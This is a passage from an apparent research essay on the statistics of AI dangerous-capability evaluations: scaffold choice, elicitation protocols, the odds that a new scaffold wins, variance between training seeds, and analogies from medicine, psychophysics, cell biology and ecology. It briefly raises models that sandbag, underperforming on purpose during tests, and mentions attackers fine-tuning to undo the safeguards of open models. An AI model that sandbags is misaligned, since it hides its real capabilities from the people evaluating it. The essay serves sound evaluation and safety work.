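Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed costs on the same leaderboard. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given cost than models did. That result depends heavily on which scaffolds the leaderboard included, and they point out that a weaker baseline would have made the specialised scaffolds look even better. Vats and Golev likewise found that scaffolds with similar success rates differed by up to a factor of 40 in the tokens they used per solved task.

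Cost matters for inability claims because attackers have budgets. Suppose an attacker has $1,000 and the model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts with either of two scaffolds. If the first scaffold costs $100 per attempt, the attacker can make 10 attempts and has a 1% chance of at least one success. If the second costs $1 per attempt, the attacker can make 1,000 attempts and the chance rises to 63%. Comparing only the success rates per attempt would not reveal this difference.

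For the same reason, a fair comparison of scaffolds needs a fixed budget as well as a fixed number of attempts. Testers could give each scaffold the money or computing power that a plausible attacker would have, and record whether the model succeeded at least once before the budget ran out.

### A protocol for elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research indicating that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute. AISI has tried to make elicitation more systematic, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for its researchers.

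The checklist begins with experimental design. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and check for leakage, which occurs when answers to the test reach the model. Kapoor and colleagues found leakage after paying for their runs. A scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included real test questions among its worked examples, so they discarded those results. Leakage inflates scores, so it would not produce a false claim that a model lacks a capability, but it could make a weak scaffold look like the best one available.

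AISI's researchers also report elicitation methods that did not work, which saves colleagues from repeating them. This is especially useful for inability claims, because readers who see only the final scaffold can't tell whether the testers chose it from two candidates or fifty.

The next steps in the checklist are to find and fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. Fixing glaring failures can matter a great deal. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had run into an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacle did not always cause the failure, but a tester who never reads the records would count every one of these failures as evidence of inability. In another case, an instruction not to guess led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold answers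 even when it had found the right information.

It is harder to know when researchers have exhausted prompting techniques, because someone can always write another prompt. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still developing.

AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, whose technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power each limit what they can get from a model. An amateur might use the model without modification, while a well-funded group could run many copies that criticise one another's work. In the notation above, each kind of attacker has a different set S, so results that support a claim about amateurs may not support one about the well-funded group.

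### Does the spread between scaffolds belong in the error bar?

A statistician might treat scaffolds as replicates, like places on the lake bottom. If the claim covers scaffolds in general and the tested ones are random draws from a larger population, the margin of error should include the variation between scaffolds, just as it should include the variation between training runs when the claim is about a training recipe.

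Counting scaffolds as replicates makes the confidence interval much wider for Gemini's results on GAIA's harder questions. Gemini scored about 69%, 75% and 86% with the three scaffolds. The best score has a standard error of at most 3.7 points from the choice of questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 93%. If the scaffolds are random draws, the quantity to estimate is the average over all scaffolds, and the estimate is 77%. The standard deviation of the three scores is 8.4 points, so the standard error is 8.4/√3, or 4.9. Because a standard deviation estimated from three scores is so imprecise, the 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction, from 56% to 98%.

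That wide interval suits someone who will use the model inside software not yet chosen. It is also a useful warning to anyone comparing two models that different teams tested with different scaffolds. Starace argues that a score from one scaffold is an estimate for that scaffold and does not describe the model alone.

For an inability claim, however, the average is the wrong quantity to estimate. Gemini scored 86% with one scaffold, so an estimate of 77% would understate a result that anyone can reproduce. Averaging would also let a tester strengthen the inability claim by adding a poor scaffold. If Gemini scored 20% with a fourth scaffold, the average would fall to 63%, although the model would be just as capable as before.

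Scaffolds also aren't random draws. Engineers design them, improve them after seeing what went wrong, and discard the ones that don't work. A tester has no list of possible scaffolds to sample from, whereas an ecologist can sample places from a map of the depth line.

A tester could approximate random draws of scaffolds by asking twenty teams to each build one for the same model, with the same budget and deadline. The teams would then be the units, and the spread of their scores would show how much results vary between teams of that kind. But a claim that the model lacks the capability would still depend on the best team's score.

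Gundlach and colleagues therefore recommend different methods for different purposes. To learn how models will perform in ordinary use, testers should keep to the scaffold that people will use. To learn the most that a system can do, they should run several scaffolds and take the best result. Epoch AI similarly prefers a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading commercial products for measuring the best performance possible. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both of its setups.

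### How likely is the next scaffold to win?

Evaluators who take the best result from several scaffolds need to know how many scaffolds are enough. They can work this out with a simple argument that assumes nothing about how scores are distributed.

Suppose testers have tried n scaffolds and someone then builds another. The scaffolds are exchangeable if every ranking of all n + 1 from best to worst is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, exactly one of them is the best, and each has the same chance of being that one. The chance that the new scaffold beats all the earlier ones is therefore

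1/(n + 1).

The chance is 25% after three scaffolds and falls to 5% only after nineteen. None of the comparisons above used nearly that many scaffolds with one model on one benchmark.

To beat n scaffolds that all scored zero, a new scaffold has to be the only one of the n + 1 that ever succeeds, and the probability of that is at most 1/(n + 1). Ties are common when a model fails everything, but they can only lower this probability. The bound describes the long-run rate over many tests of this kind, not the probability for one particular model after its scores are known.

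By the same argument, if attackers build m more scaffolds, each of the n + m scaffolds is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best one is the attackers' is m/(n + m).

| Scaffolds the testers tried | 1 new scaffold | 20 new scaffolds | 100 new scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 87% | 97% |
| 19 | 5% | 51% | 84% |
| 99 | 1% | 17% | 50% |

The chance is the same whether twenty attackers each try one new scaffold or one attacker tries twenty. To keep it at 5%, testers have to try nineteen scaffolds for every one that attackers will try. This may be possible if the attackers are a few amateurs, but it is not feasible once a model's weights are public and thousands of people are working with it.

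METR's comparison is only weak evidence that no better scaffold exists. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe and that GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so each commercial product had to beat the better of two earlier scaffolds. If all three scaffolds were exchangeable, the commercial product would fail to rank first two-thirds of the time. If the two comparisons were also independent, this would happen for both models 44% of the time. METR had also seen no major improvement in a few earlier tests with other models, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

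The formula also doesn't give the size of the improvement, only the chance of one. If the next scaffold adds 2 points to a score far below the danger threshold, the inability claim still holds, but an improvement as large as GPT-6 Astra's 37 points could easily overturn it.

### Why the next scaffold is not like the last

Treating scaffolds as exchangeable is a strong assumption, and it usually fails in a way that makes a model look safer than it is. People who build later scaffolds know more than those who built earlier ones. OpenAI found the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by studying games the model had lost, so anyone would have expected that setup to be more likely to win than one built without this knowledge.

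This problem gets worse over time because scaffolds improve while the model's weights stay the same. A company tests a model before release, but attackers can use it for as long as it is available, or indefinitely if its weights are published.

Developers also copy one another's scaffolds. Ten variations on ReAct are closer to one scaffold than to ten, because they resemble one another as patients from one clinic do. A new scaffold built on a different idea is not exchangeable with them. A developer might also train its model inside its own scaffold, so the two work unusually well together. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may explain why Claude models scored very high with Claude Code on one benchmark, though their data can't confirm it.

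The assumption also fails in the other direction when testers begin with their best ideas, because later ones then win less often than the formula predicts. But Gundlach and colleagues had too little data over time to estimate how quickly scaffolds have been improving or how much room for improvement is left. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the formula for progress, and 1/(n + 1) is better treated as an optimistic figure than as an upper limit.

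### What a plateau adds

A tester can learn more from how the score changes as effort increases than from a count of scaffolds, because the curve uses the order in which the results arrived. If the score rises steeply with each improvement, a little more work by an attacker would probably raise it again. If effort has doubled several times and the score has barely moved, more effort of the same kind will probably achieve little. Goemans and colleagues rely on such a plateau when they let testers stop once further work brings little improvement.

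When METR compared scaffolds, it checked whether the token budget was limiting the result. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per task, and its score with Claude Code still seemed to be rising near that limit. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens and the time horizon barely changed, which is good evidence that the budget was not holding the model back. The longer runs were worth doing because extrapolating from the original curve could have led to the opposite conclusion.

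But a plateau applies only to the kind of effort that the tester increased. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with six levels of reasoning effort on both setups:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted setup, the model scored 96.7% without any extra reasoning. On the standard setup, the same model gained 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points from the last three increases in effort. A tester who had only the standard results might reasonably conclude that the score was levelling off somewhere in the sixties.

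Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. A plateau in performance is therefore convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability only if it appears across several kinds of effort, including better tools, larger budgets, new scaffold designs and fine-tuning. It is more convincing still if the evaluators were trying hard to improve performance beyond the plateau.

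If a model fails every attempt, its score stays flat at zero as effort increases, which could mean that the elicitation was useless. Testers can check this by applying the same methods to easier tasks of the same kind. Suppose better scaffolds raise a model's score on beginner hacking challenges from 30% to 80% but leave its score on expert challenges at zero. The methods work on this model, so its failures on the expert challenges are stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. Testers can also give partial credit for completed steps. An agent that used to fail at the first of ten steps and now fails at the eighth is improving, even though its success rate is still zero.

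Neither check is reliable if the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on the dangerous tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this concern about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

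## Should separate training runs count as the true replicates?

Repeating attempts or changing the task or scaffold does not change a model's weights. A strict reader of Hurlbert could therefore object that the results are all measurements of one object, and that the true replicates are models from separate training runs. By that standard, almost every test of a leading model has a sample size of one. The objection matters only for claims that cover models from other runs, and only if runs of the same recipe produce noticeably different models.

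### How much do runs of one recipe differ?

To measure such differences, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models in *PolyPythias*, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same code, settings and training text, and only the seeds changed.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds. Only two models, both with 410 million parameters, scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. In both, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, had spiked during training. Some runs fail outright. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), one of three runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model under one setting never converged.

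Two runs with similar average scores can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how often two runs picked the same option on a question, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If models chose each of four options equally often, two of them would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a κ of 0.5 would mean they agreed on 62.5%. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability could therefore hold for one run and fail for another with the same average, because the two could differ on the one dangerous task. Small models get many questions wrong, though, so some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing.

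Results for somewhat larger models are mixed. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark scores varied greatly across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and they still varied substantially when runs used the same data order and differed only in their starting weights. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but their scores on one grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. Differences on individual tests partly cancel in an average, so a stable average is weak evidence that any particular skill is stable.

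### Abilities that some runs never acquire

Some skills are either present or absent in a given run, rather than varying by a few points between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

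As the models grew, the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually see something close to the most common result, and may conclude that the skill first appears at a certain size even though some smaller models already had it.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train larger language models from scratch many times, so they approximated this with two finished Alibaba models. They replaced the weights in each model's last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then trained it further on different mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% exam questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group with almost no correct answers and a group at or above the 25% expected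 from guessing. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher.

This split was not visible in the training loss, which formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 seeds. A developer who checked only that two runs had reached the same loss could easily miss that one had a skill the other lacked.

The failing runs in the exam experiment had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format. They may have known some of the answers, in which case better elicitation might have raised their scores. Poor elicitation is a less likely explanation for the results of a separate experiment with English grammar. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. The six-layer models all trained on the same mixture of data. On test sentences where the two rules gave different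 answers, most of them scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the shortcut.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside the model, in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. The study trained ten seeds at each of the same five sizes as *PolyPythias* and tested whether the models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. The models that learned it did so abruptly and at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

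The model began to succeed at the same time as useful attention patterns appeared, such as attending to the previous token. To test whether these patterns caused the success, the researchers took the checkpoint saved just before it and replaced the patterns in 16 attention heads (the parts that each compute one pattern) with those from the checkpoint just after. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint therefore had nearly everything it needed to succeed, even though it would have failed an ordinary test.

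All ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters, and so did all ten at 410 million. With ten successes at each size, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would fail is still 26%, using the same formula as for ten failures. Baherwani and colleagues also point out that their models had fewer than a billion parameters and their tasks were simple.

### Differences that arise after pretraining

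Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then train it further by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The later stages are much cheaper to repeat. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes three fine-tuning runs that taught a 35-billion-parameter Alibaba model to reason in Greek. The runs differed only in the random seed, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The researchers put the variation between runs at about twice the sampling error, which they give as 3.4 points for a test of this size.

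The run that scored 68.7 left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so formatting may explain part of its lower score. Three runs also give only a rough idea of the spread. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If the true standard deviation is 4.4, the researchers would have needed about 11 runs per method to detect the largest difference they were trying to interpret, and about 40 to detect a difference half that size.

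Reinforcement learning runs have tended to agree more closely. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes three near-repeats of a run that trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. Their average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the main benchmarks and from 26.5% to 28.5% on others. The number of training steps and the learning rate also varied, so these were not pure seed repeats. Evaluating one model a second time changed most of its benchmark scores by 0.3 to 3.7 points, so some of the difference between runs was noise in the tests.

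Other studies found similar or somewhat larger differences. Two seeds of one method in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except a hard science test, where they differed by 4.0. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model. Most standard deviations across three seeds were between one and three points, but one, on programming, was 6.9.

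All of these models are far below frontier scale. The studies that repeat pretraining use models of up to about 3 billion parameters, although van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier set of ten 7-billion-parameter models whose intermediate checkpoints are not public. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning studies use larger models, but each starts all its runs from the same pretrained model, so they leave out any variation that arises in pretraining.

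If a frontier model scores 10% on a test and the danger threshold is 50%, ordinary variation between training runs makes little difference. Even with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, another run would have to score about nine standard deviations higher to reach the threshold. Variation matters more when a score is close to the threshold, or when some runs produce an ability and others don't.

Larger models acquired the elementary skills in these studies more reliably, so a frontier model surely has them whatever its seed. But testers look for dangerous abilities at the limit of what a model can do, and small models varied most from run to run on skills at their own limit. No published experiment here shows whether frontier models vary in the same way.

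### Which claims cover other runs?

Suppose a company claims that the model it is about to release cannot help someone build a weapon. Other training runs are outside the target population, because nobody will use the models they would have produced. Chance may have determined whether this model acquired the ability, but its weights are now fixed. The company would still need to test it even if fourteen other models trained the same way lacked the ability. If another model trained the same way had the ability, the testers should look harder, because that would show that the training procedure can produce it.

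If a company finishes several training runs and releases the model with the lowest score on a dangerous task, that score probably understates the model's capability, since it may be low partly by luck. Testing the chosen model again with fresh attempts removes this bias, and the resulting claim is still about that one model.

When a claim is about a training method rather than a single model, the training runs are the units, as in any comparison of such methods. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, investigates whether filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data can make open models safer. A claim that such filtering keeps an ability out of models covers every run that uses it. A claim that a method never produces an ability is easier to refute than to support, because a single run with the ability refutes it.

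A regulator might want to exempt all models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power. The exemption would cover many recipes, including ones that nobody has written yet. Twenty runs of one recipe would be like twenty leaf bags at one spot on the lake bottom, because they would show how results vary between seeds but not between recipes. The regulator would need models from many recipes, preferably including the most efficient ones. The justification for the exemption would also become less reliable with time. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer families of models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score.

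Other runs also matter when a company makes promises about a model it has not yet trained. If one run in five acquires an ability, the next run has a 20% chance of acquiring it, whatever happened in the last one. The probability that the last run lacks the ability and the next one has it is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. These figures assume that both runs use the same recipe, but companies usually change the recipe to get a more capable model.

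The same problem arises if a company tests one model and then releases updated versions without testing them. An update that starts from the tested weights may resemble the tested model more closely than a fresh run would. But its developers have also deliberately tried to improve it, and varying the random seed doesn't capture the effect of those changes. If the company tested each new version, its claims would be about models it had tested, and it wouldn't have to predict how successors behave. That would cost far less than training enough models to support such a prediction.

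### How many runs would it take?

If a training recipe produces a dangerous ability in one run out of five, a company that trains and tests a single model has an 80% chance of getting one without it. A company that treats this result as proof that the recipe is harmless would therefore reach the wrong conclusion 80% of the time.

If 20% of training runs produce a model with the ability, the probability that n independently trained models all lack it is 0.8^n, which is 5.5% for 13 runs and 4.4% for 14. To rule out a rate of 20% or more with 95% confidence, the company therefore needs 14 runs that all lack the ability.

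The calculation assumes that testers always find the ability when a model has it. If their elicitation finds it in only half of the models that have it, only one run in ten will test positive. Fourteen runs would then all test clean 23% of the time, and the company would need 29 clean runs.

| Share of runs that acquire the ability | Chance that a single run lacks it | Clean runs needed if testers always find it | Clean runs needed if testers find it half the time |
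|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 11 |
| 20% | 80% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 | 598 |

A thousand more attempts at the same tasks do not replace any of these training runs. Better elicitation can reduce the number of runs needed, because it makes each one more informative. A handful of runs is enough for an ability that half of all runs acquire, but no company will pretrain a frontier model 59 times to rule out an ability that appears in 5% of runs.

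The 14 runs must also be independent starting from the stage at which the ability could arise. Fourteen fine-tunes of one pretrained model support a claim about fine-tuning that model, but they count as a single unit for a claim about the whole training recipe. If the pretraining run happened not to produce an ability, all 14 could lack it for the same reason.

### Every fine-tune is another attempt at elicitation

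Random seeds matter even when a claim covers only one released model, because the model can be fine-tuned. Testers fine-tune it to bring out abilities that prompts do not reveal, and users can do the same once the weights are public. Each fine-tune has its own seed, which sets the order of the examples and often the starting values of some added weights. Every fine-tune starts from the same released weights, so a new one is another attempt to elicit the same model's abilities.

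A tester who fine-tunes the Greek-reasoning model once could get the seed that scored 68.7 and conclude that the method had made the model worse. The other two seeds scored nearly eight points higher. For an inability claim, the relevant score is the best of the three, just as it is the best across scaffolds.

The arithmetic for the 14 training runs also applies to fine-tunes. If a fine-tuning method brings out an ability with one seed in five, a tester who tries one seed has an 80% chance of missing it, while an attacker who tries 20 seeds has a 99% chance of finding it. Fourteen failed fine-tunes would rule out a rate of 20%, but a rate of 10% would remain plausible, and at that rate the same attacker would succeed 88% of the time.

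Fourteen fine-tunes are at least feasible. Raoof and colleagues report that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model once on 10,000 examples took 160 chip-hours, so fourteen fine-tunes would take 2,240. Larger models need more computing, but repeating a fine-tune still takes much less than repeating the pretraining.

Fine-tunes with different seeds may still fail on the same tasks. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes nine fine-tunes of a 7-billion-parameter model, with three seeds for each of three amounts of training data. Each fine-tune got roughly 4% of the test items wrong, and all nine missed the same 18 items. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine would almost never have missed the same item. More seeds would probably not have helped much with those 18.

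With their original seed, the same researchers also saw the error rate fall from 4.9% to 3.5% as they added training data. That trend disappeared with three new seeds, whose average error rate stayed at about 4% for every amount of data. A company that used a single seed to judge whether more fine-tuning helps could therefore mistake luck for progress, or miss progress that another seed would have shown.

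Testers should vary the method and the training examples as well as the seed. Running ten seeds of one method can find a lucky run, but it gives little evidence about what a different method would bring out.

Blending the weights of two fine-tuned models gives an attacker more versions to try without any further training. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, blended two models that had been trained to program with different rewards. Some blends had weights between those of the two models, and others extended beyond them. Every blend solved the same 24.4% of the hard problems, none solved another 28.5%, and some but not all solved the remaining 47.2%. The overall success rate stayed nearly flat over a wide range of blends.

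Some of this turnover is luck, since each blend had only ten tries at each problem. But blends close together solved more of the same problems than blends far apart, which chance alone would not explain. Five selected versions also did 3.3% better than the best single one with the same total number of tries, although the researchers chose the five using the same problems on which they measured the gain. Testing only one version can therefore miss problems that a slightly altered version would solve.

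*Deep Ignorance* compares earlier attempts to undo the safeguards of open models and finds that they differ widely in the number of fine-tuning steps. One of the studies it covers reported extensive fine-tuning but gave no figures for examples or steps. Without those figures and the number of seeds, readers can't judge how hard the testers tried.

### When nobody can afford a second run

An obvious objection to requiring more training runs is that frontier developers can't provide them. König and colleagues explain that training one such model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so developers must make decisions at a scale where they can train only once. Even well below that scale, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* describes repeated pretraining runs as uncommon and cites comparisons of training methods, on models with 1 to 8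 billion parameters, that used one run per method.

The expense of training is a good reason not to demand 14 frontier runs before every release, and a claim about the released weights doesn't need them. But one run is still not evidence about many. Like the ecologists who ran unreplicated experiments but no significance tests, a company could report what it found in one model without giving a margin of error for the training recipe.

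König and colleagues examined the substitutes researchers use for repeated large training runs. They conclude that every saving in computing power depends on an assumption that researchers often do not state or cannot test.

A developer can train many small models with the same recipe and study how they vary. These are proper replicates of the small model, but to apply the result to a large one, the developer must assume that the effect stays the same or changes predictably with size. This assumption works well for the loss. One Chinese company accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. The assumption works less well for particular skills, and it sometimes fails when the training data or other settings change.

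An ability that first appears above a certain size poses a harder problem. König and colleagues point out that developers cannot learn anything about it from smaller models, and that only a larger run can confirm whether a prediction holds. The work of Zhao and colleagues suggests a partial remedy, which is to train many seeds at each small size. In their experiments, a few small runs acquired a skill well before most runs did, so training many seeds could give an earlier warning than training one. If 3 of 100 small models could do a dangerous task, the developer would know that the training recipe can produce that ability, but if none could, the ability might still appear at the next size.

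The share of successful runs may not always rise with model size. Zhao and colleagues found ranges in which larger models did worse on average at a counting task, although the successful runs kept improving. A developer who projected a steady trend from a few sizes could overestimate or underestimate the share of successful runs at other sizes.

The scatter among checkpoints saved during a single run is sometimes a fair approximation of the scatter among runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the average benefit of an extra stage of training varied by 0.2 points across three seeds, less than the 0.5-point standard deviation across checkpoints.

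But checkpoints from one run share the same starting weights and data order. In the experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, a small model that never learned to repeat the number sequence would fail at every checkpoint. Those checkpoints would show no variation, even though a model trained from another seed had already learned the task.

A developer could also continue training from an intermediate checkpoint several times with different seeds. This would show how much variation arises after the checkpoint, but not before it. König and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can measure a different effect from the intended one. For example, fine-tuning a finished model on private data for several passes tends to overstate how much it would have memorised from seeing the same data once in pretraining.

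Researchers can also run many small experiments inside one training run. They might randomly choose which documents to include in the training data, then compare how well the model remembers the included and excluded documents. The documents are the units, so one run can provide thousands. This can give a precise estimate of what the model learned from an average document in that run, provided that training on one document does not affect what the model does with another. That assumption is doubtful, because all the documents used in training change the same weights. Results from one run also cannot show how a different run would have turned out, however many documents are included.

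Developers can compare a new model with sibling models, either earlier versions or models from other companies. These are closer to the frontier than anything a researcher could train repeatedly. But they differ in more than their random seeds, and companies often keep the differences secret. König and colleagues give the example of newer architectures that seem to need less computing power. Over the same period, developers increasingly trained on material that resembles the benchmarks, so comparing release dates and scores cannot separate the effects of architecture and training data.

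It is risky to infer that a model lacks a capability because earlier models in its family lacked it. Five earlier versions might all have failed a hacking test because they lacked one necessary skill. If the developer has since added training on that skill, those failures offer little reassurance about the sixth version. Combining evidence from sibling models, small models and checkpoints helps when their weaknesses differ, but it can't rule out an ability that first appears in the next full-sized run.

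## Which other sciences draw conclusions from a single unit?

Doctors, psychologists, cell biologists, ecologists and software engineers have all had to draw conclusions from a single patient, observer, cell line, lake or program. Each field has worked out what such a study can support, and AI testers can borrow several of their rules. But a claim that a model lacks a capability also has to hold when attackers search for an input that makes the model succeed, and conclusions in these fields seldom have to withstand such a search.

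### One patient

In an N-of-1 trial, a single patient alternates between treatments, for example two weeks on a drug and two weeks on a placebo, repeated several times. The doctor compares the patient's periods on the drug with those off it, so differences between people cannot distort the result. According to *Exploring human biology with N-of-1 clinical trials* (2023), such trials can use many of the precautions of ordinary drug trials. The doctor can randomise the order of the treatments, hide from the patient which one is in use, and leave a washout period for the first drug to clear the body before the next treatment begins.

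In an N-of-1 trial, which tests a treatment on one patient, the experimental unit is the treatment period, because that is what the doctor randomises. More periods give a more precise answer about that patient. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (2026) explains that a well-designed trial can establish whether a treatment works for one person and how large the effect is. It can't establish what the treatment does for anyone else. Researchers have to combine the results of several such trials to learn that, as *Power and Design Issues in Crossover-Based N-Of-1 Clinical Trials* (2019) points out.

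Combining trials doesn't correct for unrepresentative patients. In the simulations of *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* (2019), every type of trial reached wrong conclusions about the target population when the patients did not fully represent it. Sets of N-of-1 trials did so far more often than the others because they collected more observations from each patient, which increased confidence in an answer that was wrong for the population. Similarly, ten thousand attempts by one unusual model would increase confidence in a wrong claim about its training recipe.

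A model is a better subject than a patient in one respect, because a tester can start every attempt from the same weights with an empty context, so no effects carry over from earlier attempts. N-of-1 trials suit chronic, stable conditions, and in the same simulations, effects that carried over from one treatment to the next produced extra false positives.

An inability claim differs from the conclusion of an N-of-1 trial, which compares treatments the doctor chose in advance. It is more like declaring a patient incurable. The failure of three drugs is weak evidence that a fourth will fail, and an attacker, like a doctor who keeps trying drugs, can keep trying methods until one works.

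### One observer

Psychophysics is the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, such as how much contrast a person needs to see a faint pattern. Its experiments often have only a few participants, who each complete a very large number of trials. In *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks* (2025), for example, each experiment had five or six participants, who each completed 5,940 trials.

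Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend this practice. They treat each person as a separate experiment, so a study of six people counts as six replications. The researchers can conclude that a relationship holds in each person they tested, and if it appears in all six, they have some reason to expect it in a seventh. Smith and Little accept that questions about how people in a population differ need larger samples. They cite two lasting results, Fechner's law of sensation and Ebbinghaus's law of forgetting, which each man established largely or entirely by experimenting on himself. They concede that they picked successful examples and that not every old study with one participant held up.

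Averaging over people can also hide what each person does. If every learner jumps suddenly from failure to success, but at a different moment, the group's average rises smoothly, as if everyone had learned gradually. The small models that learned to repeat number sequences did so abruptly, at different points in training, so a developer who averaged their results could wrongly conclude that each model learned gradually.

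AI testers could adopt two habits from psychophysics. Researchers measuring the limits of the visual system prefer practised observers, because people perform more consistently once they know a task. If a novice fails to see a faint pattern, the cause may be inexperience, just as a model may fail because of a poor scaffold. Psychophysicists also adjust the difficulty until the observer succeeds part of the time, then report a threshold, often the stimulus strength at which performance is midway between its lowest and highest levels. METR's time horizon is a similar threshold, with task length in place of stimulus strength. If a model always fails a test, the result shows only that its threshold is below the difficulty tested, not how far below.

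Stimulus contrast is a single number, so a curve fitted to a few values predicts performance at the values in between. Prompts and scaffolds do not lie on a scale like that, and failure with two of them does not imply failure with a third. Psychophysicists also choose the stimuli themselves, whereas an inability claim covers prompts that attackers choose. The observers in psychophysics are often members of the laboratory and have good reason to try hard, but a model may be sandbagging during the test.

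### One cell line

A cell line is a stock of cells descended from one tissue sample. Biologists can keep growing the cells and share them between laboratories. Researchers can repeat an experiment on nearly identical copies as often as they like, as they can with a file of model weights.

Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, explain which units count toward the sample size in these experiments. Suppose a biologist adds a drug to some wells (small hollows in a plastic plate) and measures the cells in each well. The experimental units are the wells rather than the cells, because all the cells in a well receive the same dose and can affect one another.

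Such an experiment can support a conclusion about one cell line, but not about a type of tissue. Hundreds of wells from one line of each type can't show whether breast cancer lines grow faster than lung cancer lines, because any two lines grow at somewhat different rates. The biologist needs several lines of each type. *Efficient expansion of XCR1+CD141+ cDC1 cells from human PBMCs* (2026), a study of immune cells grown from human blood, followed this rule. It defined the experimental unit as the cells from one donor and did not count repeated measurements as further donors.

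Many biologists still misidentify the experimental unit. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 animal studies in which researchers treated a parent and measured the offspring. They judged that 46% were pseudoreplicated and 22% had replicated correctly, while the rest gave too little information to tell.

Results from cell cultures often depend on conditions that change each time, so biologists repeat the whole experiment on several days, average the wells within each day, and count each day as one observation. Lazic and colleagues, who describe this practice, call it a scientific judgement on which opinions may differ. An AI company could similarly ask a second team to rebuild the test environment from a written description and rerun the test. A separately built version would be less likely to contain the same bugs.

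Biologists usually study a cell line as a stand-in for a tissue or for patients, so one line is a sample of one from the population they care about. Testing more dishes of that line does not add donors. The same rule applies to claims about a training recipe, but not to claims about the released weights. Cell biologists also choose their culture conditions, and no opponent is looking for a medium in which their drug stops working.

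### One lake

Ecologists sometimes manipulate an entire lake or valley, and they can rarely do the same to a second. In two well-known studies from around 1970, researchers added phosphate and nitrate to a lake in Ontario and cut down the forest in a New Hampshire watershed. The experimental unit is the whole lake or watershed, so each treatment was applied to only one unit.

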